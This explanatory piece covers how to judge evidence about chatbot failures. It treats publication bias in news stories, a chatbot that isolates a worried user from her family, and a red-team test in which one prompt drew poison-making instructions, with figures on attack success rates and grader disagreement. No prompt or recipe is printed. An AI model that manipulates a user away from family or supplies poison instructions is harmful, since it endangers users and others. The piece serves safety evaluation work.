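A fault might appear in one such chat in five or in only one in 500. Getting one bad chat in four is about 50 times as likely if the fault is common. But if 100 reporters each held four chats and only those with a story published anything, the chance of at least one story would be almost 100% with the common fault and 55% with the rare one. A published story would then be less than twice as likely if the fault is common. Another 50 or so stories should also have appeared if the fault were common, and their absence would be evidence against that.

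The user's messages led the chatbot to this output, which supports the second claim. The chatbot can isolate a worried person from her family in a long, confiding conversation, and it may do so repeatedly to someone who returns every night. The transcript makes it very likely that the chat took place, but any estimate of how common the fault is in such chats would be mostly a guess. The best next test would be to resend her first 90 messages in 100 new chats, and to run 100 more without the suspicion about her husband as a control. Only the company can find out how many users have conversations like hers.

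A safety group sends a chatbot 200 prompts asking how to make a poison, 50 times each. Of the 10,000 answers, 12 contain instructions, and all 12 come from the same prompt.

The company points out that this is a failure rate of 0.12%. An attacker would use only the prompt that works, which succeeded 24% of the time. At that rate, five tries give a 75% chance of getting instructions.

Next, someone has to judge whether the instructions are dangerous. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on such attacks and found that automated graders can disagree about the same answer. Some count anything except a refusal as harmful, while others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm. Suppose a chemist reads the 12 answers and finds that only three would work. The success rate falls to 6%, though with so few answers the true rate could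 be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. At 6%, an attacker who tries 50 times still has a 95% chance of getting at least one working recipe, but an attacker who isn't a chemist may not know which one it is.

It is close to certain that the chatbot can give this advice, and does so for one known prompt. The company should fix the fault before anyone publishes that prompt. The test provides no evidence about ordinary users, who don't ask for poison. It is much less certain that the chatbot makes anyone more dangerous. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), reports of such tests rarely include a measurement of what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. The next step is to give a second chemist an afternoon with a search engine. The fault matters much less if the chemist finds the same recipe in ten minutes, but if the chemist finds nothing, the company should treat the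 12 answers as urgent, however hard the testers had to work to get them.
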